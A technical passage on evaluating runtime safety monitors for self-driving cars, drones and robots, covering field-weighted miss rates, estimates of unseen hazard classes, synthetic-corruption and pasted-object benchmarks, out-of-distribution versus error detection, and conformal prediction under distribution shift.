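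| Mix of hazards | Stationary cars | Pedestrians | Cargo at night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly weighted test catalogue | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 15.7% |
| Field, original driving network | 90% | 8% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Field, retrained driving network | 50% | 20% | 30% | 14.0% |

For the original network, the calculation is 0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 40% = 3.0%. The catalogue's figure is five times too high because the catalogue contains far more night-time cargo than the road does. After retraining, the network avoids most of the easy hazards, so the difficult ones make up a larger share of those that remain and the monitor's miss rate rises to 14%.

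The car may still have become safer, but a developer who applied the old 3% figure to the retrained network would be far too optimistic. Terrosi and colleagues demonstrated this error.

Each hazard class's share has to come from field data, and even a class with a small share matters if the monitor often misses it. In the original mix, cargo accounts for 2% of hazards but 27% of misses. If the developer has recorded only 50 hazards, there is a 36% chance that none involved cargo. The developer might then leave the class out and calculate a miss rate of 2.2%.

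### Estimating what nobody has seen

Field data can also indicate how much a list omits. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts, developed it while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning:

unseen share ≈ number of classes seen exactly once / number of observations

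If a fleet records 500 hazards and 15 classes of hazard occur exactly once, the chance that the next hazard belongs to a class the fleet has never recorded is roughly 15/500, or 3%.

This works because setting aside each of the 500 hazards in turn shows how often a hazard would have been new, given the other 499. A hazard's class is missing from the rest only if it occurred once in total, which is true of 15 hazards. If a class has probability p, the expected value of the estimate after n observations is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all classes, while the expected unseen share is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ. The two are almost equal because the unseen share consists mainly of classes with a small p.

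The estimate can extend the exposure formula. Suppose the monitor misses 3.0% of hazards in the listed classes, and 3% of all hazards belong to unseen classes. If it missed all of the unseen hazards, its overall miss rate would be 0.97 × 3.0% + 3% = 5.9%. The estimate shows how much unseen hazards could change the result, but it does not identify them.

The unseen share of hazards also depends on how finely engineers divide them into classes. Pal and colleagues used sensor data from people doing everyday activities. When they classified the data by sensor tilt and intensity of movement as well as activity, the number of observed classes rose from 14 to 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into classes with fewer than five observations. If a developer puts every hazard into one class called "obstacle", the unseen share falls to zero, but the class then contains both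 stationary cars and walls with roads printed on them.

Developers usually check test results repeatedly and stop when the results look good enough, so they are likely to stop after a lucky run. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) constructed an upper limit on the chance that the next test will show a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. On average, their method needed 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%.

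These estimates apply only to the source of the observations. Suppose a scenario generator knows 40 classes of hazard and produces 10,000 scenarios, with every class appearing many times. No class occurs exactly once, so the estimated unseen share is zero. That is correct for the generator, but more simulated scenarios will never reveal a hazard that its programmers left out. Applying the same estimate to the road requires field data. Two of the practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed described an informal counterpart, in which release depends partly on whether the system's behaviour stays consistent as real mileage accumulates.

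Field data may still not be enough if there are very many types of rare hazard. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them may cost more than a developer can afford. Suppose 10,000 types each account for one in a million hazards, or 1% in total. After recording 10,000 hazards, engineers will have seen only about 100 of these types. If they fix all 100, the remaining types will still account for 0.99% of the original hazards.

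Li and colleagues add that their limit does not account for severity. If an event too rare to appear in any feasible sample could cause unlimited harm, sampling cannot put a limit on the expected harm.

### What a search for failures can show

A search algorithm runs a scenario, measures how close the system came to failing, changes the scenario slightly and keeps the changes that bring the system closer to failure. The program in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) starts with logs from real operation, reproduces the recorded behaviour in simulation and then alters the scenario to make it harder. It found previously unknown failures in drones. In a six-month trial at the robot manufacturer ANYbotics, an adapted version found defects in a four-legged robot's software that manual testing had missed, and the company made it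 a required check before release.

Stocco describes a related method for cars that starts from tests in which nothing went wrong. It looks for moments when an accident seemed possible, cuts the scenario down to those moments and varies them. This saves computing time by skipping long stretches of uneventful driving.

Such a search can show that a monitor has a weakness, but the proportion of failures it finds is not a field miss rate. Suppose 2% of real hazards occur in fog, but a tester deliberately draws half of 200 test hazards from fog. The monitor misses 40 of the 100 hazards in fog and 2 of the 100 in clear weather, which is 21% overall. To correct this, the tester multiplies each result by its probability on the road divided by its probability in the test. The weight is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for fog and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for clear weather:

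(40 × 0.04 + 2 × 1.96) / 200 = 2.8%

Li and colleagues show that this correction still holds when earlier results influence the choice of later tests, as long as the tester knows both probabilities at every step and the weights have an upper limit. For example, drawing a random tenth of the tests from the field mix keeps every weight at or below ten. Typical search algorithms that mutate and recombine earlier scenarios do not supply these probabilities. Weighting also cannot correct for situations the search never generates, because there is no result to multiply. A developer can use the search to find and repair weaknesses, then measure the miss rate on a separate sample with known probabilities.

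The mix of tests also affects a monitor's precision. MazraehKhatiri's drone monitor detected uncertain flight behaviour with a precision of up to 96%, but such a figure applies only to the mix of flights in the test. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% per flight has a precision of 95% if half the flights contain a hazard. If only 1% do, the same monitor has a precision of 15%.

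### What safety standards require

The main standard on unforeseen situations for cars is ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality). It addresses cases in which nothing is broken but the system's design cannot handle the situation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that SOTIF classifies scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Engineers then try to reduce the group that is both unknown and unsafe. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

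ISO 34505, published in 2025, comes closer to the exposure formula. According to *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, from the British standards body BSI, it includes methods for evaluating test cases by frequency, criticality and complexity, and for assessing how well they cover the requirements and the operating domain. Testers can use frequency to weight results in a field estimate, and criticality to help decide what to test first.

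DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry, describes the aim of a scenario set as covering the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations. European rules do not require a list of everything that could happen. The document also stresses using experience from vehicles in service to generate new scenarios.

The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). According to *ADS* (2026), an entry in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle regulations, the proposal required virtual, track and road tests, monitoring after deployment, and a documented safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs,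 the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, describes one of the new rules, UN Regulation 185, as the first to require proof of coverage with metrics and targets. This is compatible with the co-chair's account if manufacturers choose and justify their own targets. In that case, a target of 95% would mean little without the list it is measured against.

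Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal from April 2026 (also listed by GlobalAutoRegs), the choice of scenarios depends on the driving function, its operating domain and the scenarios in the safety case. These tests can show that a manufacturer's claim is wrong, but an assessor who chooses only from the manufacturer's scenarios will miss any hazards the manufacturer missed.

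### The case for a restricted operating domain

Even though nobody can list every driving situation, supporters of scenario-based testing can still defend it for a sufficiently narrow operating domain. If a shuttle drives only on one fixed route, in daylight and at low speed, the ten parameters might need two values each instead of five. That leaves 1,024 combinations, few enough to simulate 300 times each. The ISO 34502 framework, also summarised by BSI, applies to limited-access highways, so it excludes many kinds of junction and crossing traffic.

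Engineers can also classify the causes of trouble instead of whole situations. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* organises scenarios by types of disturbance and the factors behind them. A list of causes can be much shorter than a list of situations, but engineers still need to test the effects of several causes acting together.

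Restricting the domain limits what the vehicle can do, but it lets developers avoid claiming more than their evidence supports. In the testing process that Song and colleagues propose, a restricted domain is one possible outcome when evidence is insufficient for full release. Developers can then widen the domain as they collect field data.

A rule that limits a car to motorways does not keep animals, fallen cargo or pedestrians off them. The car also has to recognise when it is leaving its operating domain, for example when rain becomes too heavy, and this monitoring task needs testing too. Testing just two values of each parameter is justified only if the monitor behaves similarly at all the values in between.

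The defence therefore works best for monitors with a few measurable inputs, such as distance and speed, whose possible values follow from physics. A camera monitor receives millions of pixel values, and two images from the same road, weather and time of day can produce very different scores. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that even for their collision-avoidance system, covering the operating conditions does not guarantee uniform coverage of the network's internal representations. Restricting a camera monitor's domain shortens the list of situations, but the tests still have to sample the variety of images within each one.

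## Benchmarks built on artificial image changes

The easiest way to get a variety of test images is to alter existing photographs. One street scene can become hundreds of images with different weather, noise or objects, without building a virtual city or waiting for real fog. Researchers call such a change a synthetic shift. Most of the scene stays real, so a detector trained on real road images is less likely to reject the whole frame than it would be with a rendered one, but the part that should trigger the alarm is still artificial.

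### From computed fog to withheld classes

Computed corruptions change pixel values across the whole image. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the usual set in 2019. It has 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Noise adds a random amount to each pixel, blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and frost blends in a semi-transparent picture of frost. The disturbed laps of the small physical car used similar effects.

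Fog shows how much such a recipe can leave out. A simple physical model mixes the light from an object with the light that the fog scatters towards the camera:

brightness = t × (brightness in clear air) + (1 − t) × (brightness of the fog), where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. If half the light gets through 50 metres of fog, a car keeps half its contrast at 50 metres, a quarter at 100 metres and a sixteenth at 200 metres. Computing this requires the distance to the object shown in each pixel. The 15 corruptions use only the flat image, so their fog does not thicken with distance.

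Other benchmarks add objects. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) cuts objects such as sofas, cows and aeroplanes out of general photographs and pastes them at random sizes and positions into Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken mostly in German cities. It then adjusts the objects to match the look of the street scenes. It also adds computed fog to some backgrounds so that nobody can find the object by comparing the image with the original photograph. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) instead uses a generative model to paint the object into the scene.

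Rendering unusual objects as part of a scene avoids the edges left by cutting and pasting them into an image, but it makes the whole image artificial. The CAOS benchmark, described in V7 Labs' *A benchmark for anomaly segmentation*, includes images from a simulated driving environment, where unusual objects fit naturally into their background.

Developers can also leave the images unchanged and withhold an object class, such as motorcycles, from training so that it is unfamiliar later. Another part of CAOS does this with three classes from an American driving dataset. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) criticise the low diversity of a test with only three kinds of anomaly.

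### Three claims about the field

A good result on such images could support three different claims:

- **Accuracy:** models lose accuracy on the altered images as they would in the real condition.
- **Ranking:** the monitors that do best on the altered images also do best in the real condition.
- **Threshold:** an alarm threshold chosen on the altered images gives similar detection and false alarm rates in the real condition.

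Evidence for the accuracy claim does not establish the other two. Suppose a network recognises 80% of pedestrians on clear days and 60% in both computed and real fog, so the accuracy claim holds exactly. One monitor measures how grey the image is and scores 0.2 on clear days, 0.9 in computed fog and 0.4 in real fog. Another measures how much several networks disagree and scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 in the same conditions. With a threshold of 0.5, both monitors detect the computed fog, and the greyness monitor has the wider margin. In real fog, only the disagreement monitor raises an alarm, so neither the greyness monitor's rank nor its threshold transfers from computed fog to real fog.

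### Computed weather and real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the accuracy claim. It examines semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. The models tested ranged from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023) and included 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor. All were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street images taken in ordinary weather.

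The team tested each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions at medium strength, and on ACDC, a set of photographs taken in similar places at night and in fog, rain and snow. They measured how well the predicted areas overlapped the true ones, then calculated the correlation between the models' scores under artificial and real conditions.

| Computed corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
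|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 0.759 means the scores on computed corruptions account for about 58% of the variation between models in real conditions (0.759² ≈ 0.58). The share is 12% for fog and 7% for night. If the 26 combinations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 15 corruptions do not include rain, so real rain counts only towards the overall figure.

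How closely a computed effect resembled the real condition was a poor guide to how well it predicted performance. Computed snow looks different from real snow to people, but it best predicted performance in real snow. Computed frost predicted performance in real fog better than computed fog did, perhaps partly because the computed fog ignores distance. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

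Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to photograph such shifts. Their evidence supports a narrower use, comparing segmentation models by their average score over many corruptions. A high correlation does not mean that the losses are equally large. If every model lost 10 points in computed snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect. The study also correlates scores rather than losses, so part of the agreement may come from some models being better in any weather.

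The correlation may also come partly from the mix of old and new designs in the sample. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark by the same group that covers 76 segmentation models, found that networks built on transformers, a newer design, coped significantly better with computed corruptions than older convolutional networks. If transformers also do better in real weather, a sample containing both types will show a correlation even if results on the corruptions predict little about the differences within each type. The test would then be less useful for choosing between two similar transformers than the overall correlation of 0.759 suggests.

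### Why the ImageNet results were less favourable

Earlier work on ImageNet had reached a more sceptical conclusion. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared models on artificially altered images and on shifts that arise naturally between sets of real photographs. It found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Only training on more diverse data improved robustness to several natural shifts.

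Both results can be right because the studies tested different tasks and different image changes. The 2020 study tested classification, where a model gives the whole image one label, while a segmentation score averages over millions of pixels. Its natural shifts included newly collected photographs and objects seen from unusual angles, which blur, noise and fog do not reproduce. ACDC contains real versions of several of the artificial effects, in streets similar to those the models were trained on.

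The studies also measured robustness differently. Unlike Agnihotri and colleagues, the 2020 study removed the advantage of models that are better everywhere by counting only the accuracy a model keeps beyond what its accuracy on ordinary images predicts.

The correlation also depends on which models a study includes. The ImageNet study included models trained specifically for robustness to altered images. Such training can improve the score on computed noise without helping on new photographs, which weakens the correlation. The segmentation models had ordinary training on Cityscapes, so their correlation may not hold for a model or monitor trained on the test corruptions themselves.

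### Pasted objects and real obstacles

Neither study tested monitors. The Fishyscapes results are more useful for the ranking claim because Blum and colleagues ran the same detectors on images with pasted objects and on photographs of real obstacles. The photographs come from the Lost & Found dataset, which was recorded with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. Each detector scores every pixel by how unfamiliar it is.

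The table shows average precision, which is precision averaged over all detection rates. Random scores give an average precision equal to the share of anomalous pixels. The ranks are among all 11 scores the team tested.

| Detector | Pasted objects | Real obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Learned density, lowest over several layers | 62.1% (1st) | 4.3% (5th) |
| Disagreement with parts of the network switched off | 48.7% (3rd) | 9.8% (3rd) |
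| Extra output class for unknown objects | 45.0% (4th) | 10.3% (2nd) |
| Dirichlet network, trained to spread its answer on unknown inputs | 31.3% (7th) | 34.3% (1st) |
| Entropy of the network's ordinary output | 15.4% (10th) | 2.9% (8th) |
| Random scores | 2.5% | 0.3% |

A developer who chose a detector by its results on the pasted objects would have picked one that is nearly useless on the real ones. The order of the other scores was more stable, and the rank correlation over all 11 is about 0.65. The ranking also depends on the measure used. At a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, the Dirichlet network raises false alarms on 47% of ordinary pixels in the real photographs, the worst rate among the ten scores that reached this detection rate.

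Pasting explains at most part of the difference. Blum and colleagues name two other causes: the real obstacles are mostly very small, and many stand in car parks and industrial areas that look unlike Cityscapes.

Fishyscapes also has a version with objects from the web, renewed every three months, and a change in its procedure comes closer to isolating the effect of pasting. Between March and June 2019, the team improved the processing by adding motion blur, depth blur and glow and changing the colour adjustment. The best density detector dropped from a score of 78.9% to 41.9%, while the method with an extra output class rose from 52.9% to 56.8%. The objects were new too, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. But because the density detector lost almost half its score, it was probably reacting in part to how the objects were pasted in.

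Detector rankings also differ between sets of real photographs. Chan and colleagues collected two sets of real images for SegmentMeIfYouCan, one with 26 types of unusual object anywhere in the scene and one with 31 types of obstacle on the road ahead. They ran about ten detectors on these and on two versions of Lost & Found. The rank correlation was 0.44 between the two sets of general anomalies and 0.67 between the two sets of road obstacles. The rankings from pasted and real images in Fishyscapes therefore agreed about as well as rankings from different sets of real images. All three correlations are uncertain because each is based on so few detectors.

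The results of individual detectors changed more. One that measures distance from the Cityscapes training data had the lowest false alarm rate on the Lost & Found anomalies, 8.7% of pixels at 95% detection, but its rate on the new anomaly photographs was 87.0%. The learned density score had an average precision of 61.7% on the Lost & Found obstacles and 0.8% on the new ones. Chan and colleagues attribute such failures to unfamiliar surroundings, including road surfaces that Cityscapes does not contain. Testing on a single benchmark of real photographs therefore cannot replace testing on images from the place where the monitor will be used.

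### Thresholds chosen after the test

These benchmarks hardly test the threshold claim. Average precision covers all thresholds, and the false alarm rate at 95% detection uses a threshold that can only be set by someone who already knows where the anomalies are. When Chan and colleagues needed a single threshold, they chose the one with the best F1 on the labelled test images, separately for each dataset. This is reasonable for comparing scores, but it cannot predict how often a fixed threshold would cause alarms on another road.

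*Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues, 2018) reports a rare direct check, using a detector trained to separate road scenes from general photographs. When all the road scenes in training came from Cityscapes, the detector marked 93.76% of the pixels in Vistas, a more varied road dataset, as unfamiliar. When they came from Vistas instead, it marked only 0.01% of the pixels in Cityscapes. A car using the first detector would have stopped almost everywhere outside the towns and camera covered by its training data. Pasting objects into Cityscapes images could not have revealed this problem.

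Weather causes a similar problem because it changes familiar and unfamiliar objects together. When *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applied the same change in conditions to both, detectors that rely on statistics of the training data fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance. A benchmark that leaves all the ordinary images clear cannot show this failure.

### The edge of the pasted object

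A dog pasted into an image may have a hard outline, light from the wrong side, an implausible size or the noise of another camera. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) warns that detectors trained on such images may learn to detect these mismatches, which real obstacles do not have. Researchers call this a shortcut because the detector gets the right answer for a reason that will not apply in the field.

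Pasting familiar objects in the same way provides a control. An ideal detector of unfamiliar objects should ignore a pasted car, but one that reacts to pasting will mark the car as unfamiliar. Bevandić and colleagues built three such control sets alongside their tests with pasted and real animals. The table gives the average precision of their best detector, whose training images included pasted rectangles.

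| Test images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Animals pasted into road scenes, resized to at least 10% of the image | 87.9% |
| Animals pasted without resizing, at least 1% of the image | 78.6% |
| Real animals in road photographs | 25.6% |
| Control: familiar objects from another road dataset | 34.1% |
| Control: familiar objects moved within the same photograph | 19.7% |
| Control: familiar objects from another Cityscapes photograph | 7.6% |

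The detector had a higher average precision on familiar objects from another road dataset than on real animals. Bevandić and colleagues conclude that it detects pasted animals partly by recognising the pasting. The comparison with real animals is weak because only eight photographs contained animals that were large enough. The controls are more reliable, with between 288 and 1,873 images each.

Comparing the controls also helps identify which cue the detector reacts to. Moving an object within one photograph keeps the camera and light the same, so the only cues left are the object's outline and odd position. An object from another dataset adds traces of a different camera. An earlier version of the detector, trained on whole images from Cityscapes, scored 45.5% on objects from the other dataset but only 2.9% on objects moved within a photograph. It apparently reacted to the camera traces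 rather than the outline.

More realistic insertion reduces some of these cues but can introduce others. *Placing Objects in Context* reports that detectors trained with painted-in objects did better in most cases than those trained with pasted ones. However, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that synthetic images vary less than real ones in fine texture. A detector could use this difference just as it could use the cut edge of a pasted object. A benchmark with painted-in cows therefore needs painted-in cars as a control. If a detector marks 90% of the cows and 60% of the cars, most of its response may have nothing to do with cows.

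### Withheld classes and changing winners

Testing on a class withheld from training leaves no edge to detect, but the test works only if the class is really absent from the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a test on scanned documents in which the detector's AUROC was 0.326, far worse than chance. The training data had included memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, so the detector rated them as more familiar than other documents. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the same detector reached 0.911.

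Balachandran derived a warning sign from this mistake. If a simple classifier given the labels separates the "unfamiliar" class almost perfectly, but every detector without labels does badly, the class has probably leaked into the training data. In tests with known answers based on the network's internal features, this sign identified 18 of 20 leaks and gave one false warning in 32 clean cases. Across 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, it appeared once, for a pair that is hard to tell apart. The standard pairs therefore seem free of this error. The risk is greater when developers build a test from classes of their own data.

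Even with clean data, the best detector on one benchmark may fail on another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on 17 sets of familiar images, from satellite pictures to birds. All the detectors use a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches each class name in a list. With the threshold set so that 5% of familiar images caused a false alarm, every detector missed at least 89% of unfamiliar images on its worst dataset. Replacing only the vision-language model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

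De la Jara and colleagues trace these reversals to a difference in the evidence detectors use. Some use the level of the best match, and others use its sharpness, which is how far it stands out from the rest. Suppose one image has a best match of 0.30 and an average of 0.28, while another has 0.22 and 0.12. A detector based on level would rate the first image as more familiar, but one based on sharpness would rate the second higher. For bird photographs, a detector based on level missed 2% of unfamiliar images and one based on sharpness missed 23%. On ImageNet, sharpness worked better. Developers can therefore choose a detector better by testing both kinds of evidence on images from the intended place of use than by relying on benchmark rankings.

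### Unfamiliar input and wrong answer

All these benchmarks score a detector on how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs, but a runtime monitor should prevent the harm that follows from a wrong answer. Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers only partly overlap, as the rare European traffic sign showed. The table lists the four combinations and how a tester would count an alarm in each.

| Input | Network's answer | Example | If the test is about unfamiliar input | If the test is about errors |
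|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | Pedestrian on a clear day, recognised | False alarm | False alarm |
| Familiar | Wrong | Pedestrian on a clear day, missed | False alarm | Correct alarm |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Pedestrian in light fog, recognised | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Cow on the road, labelled as road | Correct alarm | Correct alarm |

Suppose a network gets 45 of 900 familiar test images wrong and 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar input flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar images and has an AUROC of 1.0. Used as an error monitor, it catches 60 of the 105 errors (57%) and raises false alarms on 40 of the 895 correct answers.

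*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) confirms experimentally that the difference matters in practice. Very good results at detecting unfamiliar input gave a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on those results did not identify the one that was best at detecting errors. Blum and colleagues saw something similar on difficult real driving images. The entropy of the network's ordinary output, which had done badly on real obstacles, reached an average precision of 68.4% at detecting the network's errors. The Dirichlet network, which had done best on real obstacles, reached 65.0%, and a random baseline reached 38.9%.

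Researchers disagree about which changes a detector should report. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes one camp's view that models should cope with every change in conditions and detectors should flag only new kinds of object. The paper objects that some changes ruin the input, so no model should be expected to answer. Scoring detectors by the network's errors avoids this dispute, because light fog then justifies an alarm only when it makes the network fail. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes this approach and points out that even the training data often contain images the network gets wrong.

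The two definitions nearly coincide for objects outside the network's classes, because a network with no class for cows cannot label a cow correctly. Pasted and withheld objects can therefore serve for both kinds of test, provided the controls rule out shortcuts. The definitions differ for noise, fog and darkness, so testers need to check the network's answer on each altered image, and again after every retraining.

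An error is not always a hazard. Fishyscapes, for example, puts many of its birds and aeroplanes in the upper half of the image, where a wrong label rarely matters to a braking car. The obstacle set of SegmentMeIfYouCan counts only objects on the road, which brings it closer to the braking monitor's task. But it contains only still photographs, so it cannot show whether an alarm would have come early enough for the car to stop.

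## Combining many simulated tests with a few real ones

A developer of a braking monitor may have 10,000 simulated hazards and enough money to stage 100 real ones on a test track. The real trials alone leave a wide margin of uncertainty, and the simulation differs from real driving. Four methods combine the two kinds of evidence to assess the monitor on a real car.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Weakest assumption |
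|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | Simulated miss rate; a limit ε on how much real hazards differ from simulated ones | Upper limit on the real miss rate | Someone knows ε |
| Conformal prediction | Scores from K calibration runs; an acceptable error rate | Alarm threshold | The next real run resembles the calibration runs, or differs by at most ε |
| Control variates | Real trials that each have a simulated twin; many more simulated runs | Estimate of the real rate, with a margin of error | The real trials and the extra simulated runs are both fair samples of real use |
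| Bayesian combination | Simulated results, a weight for them, and real results | Probability of each possible miss rate | The weight is right |

### A worst-case bound

The bound uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each kind of hazard. Suppose stationary cars, pedestrians and fallen cargo make up 60%, 30% and 10% of simulated hazards but 55%, 30% and 15% of real ones. The differences are 5, 0 and 5 percentage points, so the distance is 5%, or ε = 0.05.

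The distance is also the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. One such event is that the monitor misses the hazard. Therefore:

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + ε

With a simulated miss rate of 1% and ε = 0.05, the real miss rate is at most 6%. It can reach 6% if, for example, the monitor misses all dark cargo and nothing else, and dark cargo makes up 1% of simulated hazards but 6% of real ones.

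More simulation makes the first term more certain but does not change the second. After 30,000 simulated hazards without a miss, the simulated rate is below 0.01% with 95% confidence, but the bound is still 5.01%.

The size of ε depends on what engineers compare. If a program can tell every rendered image from every real one, the distance between the two sets of images is 1 and the bound is useless. Comparing the monitor's scores instead can give a much smaller value, because calculating a score from each run can reduce the distance but never increase it. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) use this standard result in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*.

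Measuring the distance between simulated and real scores requires real hazards, however, and a developer who has them can count the misses directly. Counting is also easier, because ε has to cover every possible event and the miss rate concerns only one. The bound is therefore more useful for calculating how large a difference is acceptable. If a developer measured a 1% miss rate in simulation and needs at most 3% on the road, the claim holds for any difference up to ε = 0.02. Assessors can then discuss whether the simulator is that accurate.

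### Thresholds from calibration runs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Suppose a developer has 99 calibration hazards and accepts a miss rate of 5%. The developer sets the threshold at the monitor's fifth-lowest peak score on those hazards. If the next hazard comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold.

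Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule for an upper limit on a new value. With K calibration values and an acceptable error rate δ, the limit is the p-th smallest value, where

p = (K + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

Low scores indicate hazards, so the developer negates the scores before applying the rule. The 95th smallest negated score corresponds to the fifth lowest original score. The rule needs at least 19 calibration runs for an error rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer runs, p exceeds K and no finite limit exists.

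The 5% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A developer who collects 99 hazards has a 5% chance of ending up with a true miss rate above 9%. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor monitor can meet it with a threshold so low that the car brakes constantly.

One example that uses simulated hazards is a flight-test monitor. Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour nobody knows yet, and need a warning early enough to break off. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other. They varied the aircraft's parameters at random until they had 50 runs in which sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second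 ahead and compares it with the stored safe and unsafe runs. The alarm threshold comes from the 50 unsafe runs.

The monitor's miss rate stayed below the chosen limit across ten such calibration sets, each tested on 500 further simulated runs. The theory treats the real aircraft as one more draw from the simulated range of parameters. In the model, those parameters fix the whole flight, so for a given aircraft the monitor either warns in time on every repeat of the manoeuvre or on none. A 5% miss rate therefore means that the monitor fails for 5% of possible aircraft, not on 5% of a particular aircraft's flights.

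### Allowing for a shift

If real runs differ from simulated ones by at most ε in total variation, the developer can reserve part of the acceptable error for that difference. In the robust version that Zhao and colleagues use, the rule becomes

p = (K + 1) × (1 − δ + ε), rounded up

With 999 simulated hazards and an acceptable miss rate of 5%, the ordinary threshold is the 50th lowest score. With ε = 0.03, it is the 20th lowest, so the monitor raises more alarms. With ε = 0.05, p is 1,000 and no threshold is low enough. As with the worst-case bound, simulation alone cannot guarantee a miss rate of ε or less.

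The monitors of Zhao and colleagues predict how the rest of a run will go and by what margin it will meet a written safety requirement. Conformal prediction determines how much to subtract from the predicted margin so that the real margin is at least as large as the result in 80% of runs. In their first example, an F-16 must stay above 60 feet, and the flights that stand in for real ones have slightly more random variation in altitude than the calibration flights. Only the robust version of conformal prediction reached 80% on those flights.

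Their second example is a robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector. The calibration runs start with the box in a 20 by 20 centimetre square, and the "real" runs shift this square by one centimetre along both axes. The two squares overlap by about 90%, so the distributions of starting positions differ by roughly 0.10 in total variation. The team estimated a distance of 0.051 between the distributions of the monitor's prediction errors, which fits the rule that calculating a score can reduce the distance.

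In a follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to groups of drones. They lowered the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9 and estimated values of ε between 0.077 and 0.172, depending on the requirement and the number of drones. A speed change of less than 2% therefore used up 8 to 17 of the 20 percentage points of acceptable error. Real changes in wind or battery charge could easily be larger.

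Both papers use a second simulator setting in place of the real machine. The teams estimated ε from 800 runs in each setting for the robot arm, and from 800 runs in one setting and 500 in the other for the drones. A developer with 500 real runs could calibrate on them directly and would need neither the simulator nor ε. The guarantee also requires an upper limit on ε, but the teams' figures are only best guesses of its value.

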